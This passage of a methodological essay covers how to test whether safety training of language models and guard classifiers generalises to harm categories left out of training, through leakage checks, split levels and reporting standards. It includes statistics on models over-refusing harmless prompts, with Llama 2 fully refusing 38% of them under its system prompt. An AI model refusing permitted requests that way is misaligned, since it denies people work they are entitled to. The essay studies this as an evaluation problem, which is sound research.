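To find out which features depended on particular data sets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features. The malicious-prompt classifier gives each feature a weight, and the retention of a feature shows how well that weight survives:

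retention = the lowest value of (weight with one data set left out / weight with all data sets)

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever data set is left out. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

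Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the drop. Removing all 14 from the Llama classifier changed its average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. In another experiment, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the data set lowered accuracy on left-out data sets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a data set therefore seem to carry some information about harm too, so an evaluator can't simply remove the style. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

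Fomin also left out whole kinds of prompt, each drawn from several data sets. These are the accuracies for Llama, in per cent:

| Kind of prompt | One data set left out | Whole kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 data sets) | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks (2) | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect injection (3) | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts (5) | 94.2 | 90.5 |

For harmful requests, the second data set had been a great help. Leaving out a data set removes its style but can keep its topics in training, while a category split removes the topic but can keep the style. An evaluator who wants to rule out both kinds of help has to remove both. In this invented example, the test prompts are fraud requests from data set A:

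| Training data | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Everything | 95% |
| No fraud, but other prompts from A | 88% |
| Fraud from other data sets, but nothing from A | 80% |
| No fraud and nothing from A | 60% |

The exclusion gap is 7 points with A in training and 20 points without it, so the familiar style had hidden much of how the model depended on fraud examples. The comparison requires fraud prompts from at least two sources, and preferably more. When Fomin left out each data set of harmful requests in turn, the classifier caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% in HarmBench.

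Islam and Surdeanu's topic-exclusion test has this weakness, because its training and test prompts all come from WildGuardMix. Their other results suggest that the source matters. With all topics in training, a model of the same size had an F1 of 86.9 on WildGuardMix and 82.1 on AEGIS 2.0, a drop of about 5 points. Leaving out a topic lowered F1 by at most one point in three of the four cases. On ToxicChat, where harmful prompts are rare, its F1 was 55.3.

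A finer split makes the problem worse. If the evaluator leaves out only phishing, the model still trains on other fraud prompts that the same people may have written from the same instructions. Leaving out all fraud removes those prompts, but not the same source's prompts about other harms. The exclusion gap will instead be too large if all the fraud prompts come from their own data set, because leaving them out removes both the topic and the style.

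### Shared wording

Prompts from different sources can still use the same words. Jaccard similarity is a simple measure of this overlap. It divides the number of distinct words that two prompts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either one.

After common words such as "how" and "a" are removed, the prompts "How do I forge a passport?" and "How do I forge a signature?" share one of three distinct words ("forge", "passport" and "signature"), so their similarity is 0.33. The evaluator can also keep the common words and count pairs of neighbouring words. The prompts then share four of six distinct pairs, a similarity of 0.67, because this measure also reflects the sentence pattern.

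The maximum Jaccard similarity of a test prompt is its highest Jaccard similarity to any training prompt. It is more useful than the average because most training prompts are unrelated to a given test prompt, but one near-copy may be enough to teach the model the answer.

Islam and Surdeanu calculated this measure between data sets and called values below 0.3 low. About 93% of the WildGuardMix test prompts had low similarity to the AEGIS 2.0 training prompts. Only 58% of the AEGIS test prompts had low similarity to the WildGuardMix training prompts, and 10% scored 0.9 or more. Counting word pairs still puts 9% at that level, so these are mostly near-copies rather than short prompts that share a word. The score of 82.1 on AEGIS after training on WildGuardMix is therefore probably somewhat too high.

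These figures don't compare the left-out topics with the remaining ones, so they can't show whether shared words helped the guard model recognise fraud. An evaluator could measure how similar each left-out fraud prompt is to the closest harmful prompt that stayed in training, then report results separately for prompts with high and low similarity. If the model flags 95% of the prompts above 0.3 and 50% of those below, it probably relies heavily on wording.

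Jaccard similarity misses paraphrases. "Steal a car" and "take a vehicle without permission" have a similarity of zero after common words are removed. Similarity also tends to be low for long prompts, such as jailbreaks that wrap a request in a story, because the extra words increase the total number of distinct words. The maximum similarity to a training prompt rises with the size of the training set, because more prompts give more chances of a match, so comparisons between splits should use training samples of equal size.

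Shared wording is a bigger problem with a fine split. Requests for different kinds of fraud share many words, such as "bank", "fake" and "account", and a coarse split removes most of these prompts together.

### The two-sample test

A broader check is to train a classifier to tell the training prompts from the test prompts. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) presents this as a way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. If they do, no classifier can beat guessing on new examples, and the AUC will be about 0.5. An AUC near 1 means the two sets are easy to tell apart.

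*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* shows that its three safety benchmarks differ from its training data by training a simple classifier on prompt embeddings to tell them apart. The classifier's AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. Between two halves of the training data, it was 0.503, about what chance would give.

The benchmarks clearly differ from the training prompts, but the test doesn't show how. The two AdvBench prompts quoted in the study are commands, beginning "Develop a script" and "Outline a plan", while the quoted training prompts are questions. A classifier could tell benchmark prompts from training prompts by grammar alone, even if both covered the same harms.

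A high AUC can also hide a group of training prompts that closely resemble the test prompts. In the earlier invented taxonomy, 5,900 training prompts remain after the evaluator leaves out phishing, and 400 of them concern other kinds of fraud. Suppose the classifier can't distinguish phishing from other fraud at all, but separates it perfectly from everything else. The AUC is the chance that a random phishing prompt gets a higher score than a random training prompt, with ties counting as half:

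AUC = 5,500/5,900 + ½ × 400/5,900 = 0.97

This AUC is as high as the one for HEx-PHI, even though the classifier can't tell 400 of the training prompts from the test prompts. A low AUC is therefore more informative than a high one. An AUC of 0.6, for example, would give the evaluator good reason to doubt that the left-out category was really new.

A finer split makes this check less reliable because similar sibling categories stay in training and there are fewer test prompts. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that part of the sample must be used to train the classifier, which makes the method unsuitable for small data sets.

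### Earlier exposure

A released chat model was probably trained on examples of the left-out harm before the experiment, both in pretraining and in its developer's safety training. If it already refuses requests for help with fraud, leaving fraud out of further training will make little difference.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* mainly uses models with their refusals removed, but it also repeats the training on the original versions, which already refused almost everything in the benchmarks. After standard preference training, the original models' harm rates were between 0 and 6.7%, with five of the nine results at or near zero. A leave-one-category-out test on such models would show almost no exclusion gap at any level of the taxonomy.

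Starting from a helpful-only model avoids this problem if the evaluator measures the model's harm rate before safety training. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports that a helpful-only Mistral-7B answered 94.2% of 240 HarmBench prompts harmfully. From that baseline, a later fall in the harm rate must come from the new training. A helpful-only model built directly from a pretrained one, as in the experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues, is also a better starting point than a chat model with its refusals removed, which may keep other effects of its safety training.

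Neither precaution removes what the model learned in pretraining. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that pretrained models don't refuse but already represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, in much the same way as the chat models made from them. Safety training may therefore only have to connect refusal to this existing distinction. A baseline of 94.2% shows that the model doesn't refuse, but the model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

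Some developers now include safety examples in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web texts into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. In a test of harmful completions, this lowered the attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in another version, before any fine-tuning. An evaluator who starts from a pretrained model should check whether its developer included similar material in the pretraining data.

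Del Pinal and colleagues favour the explanation that safety training brings out a character learned in pretraining. If they are right, generalisation depends partly on what the model saw earlier. The test can then show whether refusal spreads to a harm missing from safety training, but not whether the model could handle a harm it had never encountered. Before safety training, the evaluator can ask the helpful-only model whether each left-out request is harmful. If it usually answers correctly, the test mainly measures the spread of refusal.

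Knowledge from pretraining is more likely to explain success on a left-out category when the split is coarse. Almost any pretraining corpus will contain a great deal about violence or crime, while a narrow and recent type of fraud may be absent. A coarse split also removes sibling categories from the training set, so more of the remaining success could come from what the model already knew.

### Refusing too much

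A model that refuses everything would pass, so the evaluator also needs harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others place violence in a video game or ask about a historical event. *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful prompts, made by slightly changing the harmless ones, so that a model can't pass by answering everything.

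The table gives refusal rates, in per cent, for four of the 2023 systems tested. In a partial refusal, a system might object to "killing time" at an airport and then suggest ways to do it.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial | Harmful: full refusal | Harmful: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2, without it | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
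| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 | 12.5 |

On the harmful prompts alone, Llama 2 with its system prompt (standing instructions from its developer) looks slightly better than GPT-4, but the harmless prompts show that this is partly because it refuses far too much. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with a safe context, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such errors to lexical overfitting, where a model reacts to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

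The way developers write refusals may contribute to this. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that refusal statements in the training answers encourage models to rely on superficial cues. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety at a similar level. Evaluators who compare two training methods on a left-out category should therefore compare their false refusals too.

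Islam and Surdeanu ran XSTest on their guard model. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it labelled unsafe, in per cent:

| Training data | 86 million parameters | 304 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 40.0 | 22.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| ToxicChat | 6.8 | 11.2 |

The smaller model raised about seven times as many false alarms after training on AEGIS as after training on WildGuardMix, perhaps partly because WildGuardMix includes harmless look-alikes. The topic-exclusion test used the smaller model and WildGuardMix, a combination with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. With a rate that low, blanket flagging probably doesn't explain the success on fraud and violence. But the rate was measured on the model trained on every topic, and leaving topics out could change it.

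In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the trained models refused at most 1.6% of the XSTest prompts on average, so excessive refusal can't explain much of the fall in their harm rates. A low refusal rate on XSTest is still only limited evidence that a model doesn't refuse excessively. Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal specific weaknesses but passing it doesn't establish a general strength. The prompts are short English questions, and their ten types don't correspond to harm categories.

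A model can also appear safe because its answers make no sense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of fine-tuned models whose incoherent answers led to unreliable safety judgements. The evaluator can detect this problem by asking the model a few ordinary questions, and should count incoherent answers separately from refusals.

A model that refuses everything passes at any granularity, but one that refuses everything about a topic does best on a fine split. After training on other kinds of fraud, it might refuse any request that mentions a bank. It would pass a test on phishing, and a general set of harmless prompts might contain too few about banks to reveal the problem. The evaluator therefore needs harmless prompts on the left-out topic, such as "How do banks spot forged signatures?" Suppose one model refuses 90% of phishing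 requests and 85% of harmless questions about banks, while another refuses 75% and 5%. The second has the lower score on the left-out category but is much better at telling fraud from ordinary banking.

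## Which level should an evaluator leave out, and what should the report say?

Evaluators should choose the level based on the claim they want to support. Leaving out a narrow subcategory suits a claim about new variants of known harms, while leaving out a broad category suits a claim about new kinds of harm. An evaluator who wants to support both can leave out a subcategory, then the hazard it belongs to, then the wider group, and test every model on the same prompts. This takes seven training runs for one hazard.

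### Matching the split to the claim

| Claim about the model | What to leave out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses new variants of a known harm | One subcategory | Investment scams, with other fraud kept in training |
| It refuses a new kind of harm | A whole hazard or group of hazards | All nonviolent crimes |
| It already behaves as a future policy will require | Everything that one existing rule covers | All impersonation, whether for scams, defamation or disinformation |

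A new policy needs its own kind of split because a single company rule can cover parts of several hazard categories. A ban on impersonation, for example, covers some fraud, some defamation and some political disinformation. To simulate adding such a rule, the evaluator removes everything that a similar existing rule covers, whatever its hazard label.

Evaluators sometimes claim more than their split supports. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* left out only privacy but concluded that its reference models transfer to "unseen categories". That test supports a claim about privacy, but a claim about categories in general would require leaving out several others in turn.

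To check for this problem, Baygin and colleagues recommend unit escalation, which means repeating the evaluation at the level the claim implies, such as patients instead of images. A marked drop in performance shows that the original split tested an easier problem. By the same logic, an evaluator who left out only phishing but wants to make a claim about fraud should rerun the test with all fraud left out.

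Past misuse can help an evaluator judge how new the next harm is likely to be. In chemistry, *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that splits that make the test molecules very different from the training ones can give results that are too pessimistic, and that splitting by date gave the most realistic estimates. A developer with dated records of misuse could similarly train on the older requests and test on the newer ones. If most of the newer requests are variants of older ones, a fine split is closer to what the model will face. Such records are little help in predicting rare and serious harms that nobody has attempted yet, so a coarse split is still worth running for those.

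### Three levels of one hazard

Nonviolent crimes, one of the 12 hazards in *AILuminate*, is a good choice for a full design because its definition names six subcategories. The evaluator first leaves out financial crimes (fraud, scams and money laundering), then all nonviolent crimes, and finally all nonphysical hazards, which also include privacy, hate, defamation and intellectual property.

MLCommons, in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, asks developers not to train on its practice prompts, because a model trained on them will score well without becoming much safer in general. The evaluator therefore has to collect other training prompts and label them using the benchmark's definitions.

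Suppose there are 14,400 harmful training prompts, 1,200 for each hazard, with 200 for each subcategory of nonviolent crimes. Strict exclusion also removes prompts that touch the left-out category but have a different label:

| Left out | Prompts with that label | Others that touch it | Total removed | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crimes | 200 | 100 | 300 | 14,100 |
| Nonviolent crimes | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 | 12,800 |
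| Nonphysical hazards | 6,000 | 600 | 6,600 | 7,800 |

Each level needs its own size-matched control, which loses the same number of prompts but none that involve the left-out category. At the widest level, the evaluator has to remove 6,600 of the 7,800 prompts about other harms to build this control. Nonphysical hazards then make up 85% of the control's training data, compared with 46% of the original data. The control may refuse requests about financial crimes more often than it would with the original mixture, so the comparison at that level is rough.

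The seven training runs are one on the full data, three with a category left out, and three controls. The helpful-only starting model needs no new training. Results vary by chance between runs, so the evaluator should repeat each one with, say, three random seeds, making 21 runs in total. Adding a second hazard from the same group, such as privacy, takes four more runs per seed, because the evaluator can reuse the two group-level models.

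Retraining a large model 21 times may still cost too much, although the evaluator repeats only the safety training, which can be short. Del Pinal and colleagues trained each of their 12 models on 1,000 examples. Using a smaller model from the same family would reduce the cost further, but its results may not hold for the larger one. The evaluator can also start with the widest level. If leaving out all nonphysical hazards barely changes the refusal rate, the narrower omissions will probably change it even less, and the evaluator can skip them. To avoid bias, the evaluator should decide in advance how small a change justifies stopping.

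Developers who object to leaving weapons or child sexual exploitation out of safety training can omit these harms from an experimental model's training and still train the released model on everything. The experiment then measures how well the training method generalises, which is indirect evidence about the released model.

The experimental model should be no more willing to help with weapons than the helpful-only model it started from. If the starting model is capable enough to give real help, both need strict security, and a weaker model is the safer choice for the experiment. Guard models don't pose this problem because they only output a label.

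### The same test at every level

All the models should answer the same test prompts, for example 300 requests about financial crimes. If the evaluator used a new test set at each level, the test set for the widest level would also include requests about copyright and defamation. A lower refusal rate could then come from the change in prompts instead of the change in training.

The scoring method must also stay the same. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five safety benchmarks whose categories all come from major AI providers' policies. They collected answers from 13 open models to every benchmark's prompts, then scored each answer with all five benchmarks' methods. On one set of prompts, the share of answers scored as unsafe ranged from about 12% to 97%, depending on the method.

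In the study, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation 0.155 versus 0.099). The researchers call this difference suggestive because the sample is small. Still, the scorer's effect is large enough that an evaluator who changed scorers between levels could mistake it for an exclusion gap.

The test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do banks detect money laundering?", at every level. The amount of safety training differs greatly between levels, which could affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) similarly measured false refusals after training on safety data sets of several sizes.

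Some subcategories have too few prompts to test. The public sample of the AILuminate practice set contains a tenth of its prompts, or about 100 per hazard. If these are spread evenly over the six kinds of nonviolent crime, only about 17 concern financial crimes, and a refusal rate of 90% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. The full practice set, which MLCommons provides on request, would have about 167, and the evaluator could also write more. If neither is possible, the evaluator should leave out two related subcategories together rather than report a result from 17 prompts.

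Rewording the same few requests doesn't solve the problem, and it can cause leakage. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, recommends keeping all the data from one patient on the same side of a split. All versions of a harmful request should likewise stay together. It is safest to divide the original requests between training and testing before rewording them.

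### Flat, gradual and sudden results

Here are three invented outcomes, with refusal rates in per cent on the 300 financial crime prompts. The starting model refuses 10% of these prompts, and the controls are the same in all three.

| Training data | Flat | Gradual decline | Sudden drop | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95 | 95 | 95 | – |
| Without financial crimes | 94 | 88 | 93 | 95 |
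| Without nonviolent crimes | 93 | 76 | 67 | 94 |
| Without nonphysical hazards | 91 | 61 | 65 | 92 |

In the flat outcome, the model still refuses 91% of the prompts after training without any nonphysical hazards, one point less than its control. The recovered share is 81/85 = 0.95. This is good evidence that the training method extends to financial crimes even when the training data contains nothing closely related. But if refusals of harmless questions about money rose from 4% to 40% at the widest level, the model might just be refusing more requests of every kind.

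The gradual decline suggests that closely and more distantly related data both help. Other nonviolent crimes partly make up for the missing financial examples, and when those crimes are also excluded, the remaining nonphysical hazards make up for some of the loss. The evaluator could tell a developer to expect fairly good results on a new type of scam and much worse results on a harm with no closely related examples in training. A single exclusion gap would support only one of these statements.

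In the sudden-drop case, leaving out financial crimes alone lowers the rate by 2 points, which is about one standard error with 300 prompts. Leaving out all nonviolent crimes lowers it by 28 points. The model therefore depends heavily on the sibling subcategories, and an evaluator who ran only the fine split would have missed this. Removing the other nonphysical hazards too lowers the rate by another 2 points, but the control also falls by 2 points, so those hazards probably contribute little.

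Five more runs, each leaving out financial crimes and one sibling, would show which siblings matter most.

Refusals could also fall to 60% at the first step, when the evaluator leaves out only financial crimes, and stay there at later steps. The model would then need examples of financial crimes themselves, because examples of related harms would be a poor substitute.

### Clusters in place of categories

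An evaluator can cluster prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and leave out one cluster instead of an official category. This works on unlabelled data, and it can keep similar prompts together even if the official categories separate them.

Clusters can also reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) grouped social media posts by the internal representations of hate speech classifiers, then tested the classifiers on the clusters farthest from the rest. On Reddit posts, the F1 score for hate speech fell from about 82 with random splits to mostly between 0 and 25.

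In a second data set, the classifiers trained on the remaining clusters did about as well as usual on a separate, ordinary test set, so the training data did not cause the drop in performance. A split made with one model was also difficult for the others. The researchers found no clear surface property, such as sentence length, that explained the drop.

A harder test isn't necessarily more realistic, and Züfle and colleagues say that their splits probably underestimate performance in real use. In one split they plotted, the test posts lay between the regions for hateful and harmless posts. The method had therefore selected borderline cases, which are difficult for a different reason than posts on an unfamiliar topic.

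Clustering also requires many decisions. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) clustered prompts from five safety data sets, including AILuminate, in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. One method for choosing the number of clusters gave five and another gave six. They chose six, partly because an existing taxonomy had led them to expect more. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used clustering to merge the risk categories of many data sets. The researchers aimed for 15 to 20 clusters because earlier taxonomies had about that many, and they chose the final settings partly by looking at the results. Their method can also put the same item in different clusters on different runs.

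No algorithm removes the need for such choices. *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that none of the clustering algorithms it tested was consistently best.

The clusters may also reflect where the prompts came from. Bennion's group found that one data set concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Typical prompts in these two were over 700 characters long, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three. So leaving out a privacy cluster could remove not only a topic but also much of one data set and its long prompts.

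Some harms don't form a single cluster. *HarmProfile* (2026) maps harmful text written by leading models and shows tight clusters for hate, privacy and sexual content, but fraud is scattered and overlaps with other harms. An evaluator who left out one cluster might remove only a few kinds of fraud.

Clusters work better as an additional test than as the main one. A developer can act on the finding that "the model fails on financial crimes when it hasn't trained on them", but if the finding is "the model fails on cluster 4", someone first has to work out what cluster 4 contains.

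### Two taxonomies side by side

The evaluator can also repeat the experiment with a second taxonomy. They might remove financial crimes as AILuminate defines them in one run and fraud as a company's policy defines it in another, then give both models the same 300 prompts. Similar results would show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact boundaries of one taxonomy's category. At one level of granularity, this adds two runs per seed, one with the category left out and one control.

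Agreement between lists is weaker evidence when both draw on the same sources, as many do. Disagreement is also hard to interpret if each list comes with its own test prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether each of ten harm categories measures the same thing in every benchmark. If it does, benchmarks should rank models similarly on that category, and more similarly than a single benchmark ranks them on two different harms. Only four of the ten categories met this standard. Benchmarks agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning. Comparing two taxonomies is therefore more likely to be informative for financial crimes than for privacy.

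A new version of a list can cause the same difficulty. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* lists 13 hazards, and the next version has 12. MLCommons also plans to add categories for different levels of suicidal thinking, and it may replace prompts over time. An evaluator can't prevent these changes, but can save the definitions and the label of every prompt. Later researchers can then apply the old definitions to new data, or relabel the old data and repeat the test.

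### Averages and choices made afterwards

An average of the three levels is easy to compare between models, but the gradual decline and the sudden drop both average 75%, although they support different conclusions about new variants of fraud. A weighted average makes more sense if the evaluator can estimate how often each situation will occur. Suppose 90% of new misuse resembles the fine split, 8% the middle level and 2% the widest. The expected refusal rates are then 86.5% for the gradual decline and 90.4% for the sudden drop. These weights are guesses, and the rare cases may be the most harmful, so the report should also give the result for each level.

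Averages over a few hazards have a similar weakness. Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example in which a medical classifier is 89%, 80% and 61% accurate when each of three centres is left out in turn. The average of 76.7% hides the serious problem at the third centre.

The greatest risk is choosing the level after seeing the results. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a researcher who compares 50 versions of a classifier on the same 200 test cases. The best version scores 92.0% on those cases but only 86.0% on 200 untouched ones, because the researcher selected it partly for luck. Choosing a level afterwards can be worse because the levels differ in difficulty. In the sudden-drop example, an evaluator could report a gap of either 2 or 30 points even if luck played no part.

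The remedy is to write down the claim, the level and the stopping rule before training begins, and to publish the results for every level tested. If the evaluator doesn't know enough to choose a level in advance, it is reasonable to explore several levels on one hazard, label those results exploratory, and test the conclusion on another hazard at a level fixed beforehand.

### What the report must state

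Guidance from other areas of machine learning covers much of what a report needs. Baygin and colleagues' 14-item checklist starts with the claim and the unit that will be new, and they advise completing it before opening the final test set. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) provides a template that requires researchers to argue precisely why no information leaked from the test data into training. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, recommends reporting the random seed so that others can recreate the split.

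*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) proposes evaluation cards, small charts that show how the test data differ from the training data and at which stage of training the difference arises. A card for a leave-one-category-out test would show that the category was missing from safety training but could still have appeared in the pretraining data.

For a leave-one-category-out test, the report should state at least:

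- the claim, the level chosen to test it, and whether the evaluator chose that level before seeing any results
- the taxonomy, its version, and the full definition of the left-out category
- the number of prompts removed, including those with other labels, and the related categories that stayed in training
- the starting model and any safety training it had already received
- the refusal rates of the starting model, the fully trained model, the model trained without the category and the size-matched control, with the number of test prompts and the uncertainty
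- the scoring method, including any judge model and its instructions
- the refusal rate on harmless look-alikes for each model
- the results for every level, hazard and taxonomy tested, including unfavourable ones
- the random seeds and prompt identifiers that others would need to rebuild the split
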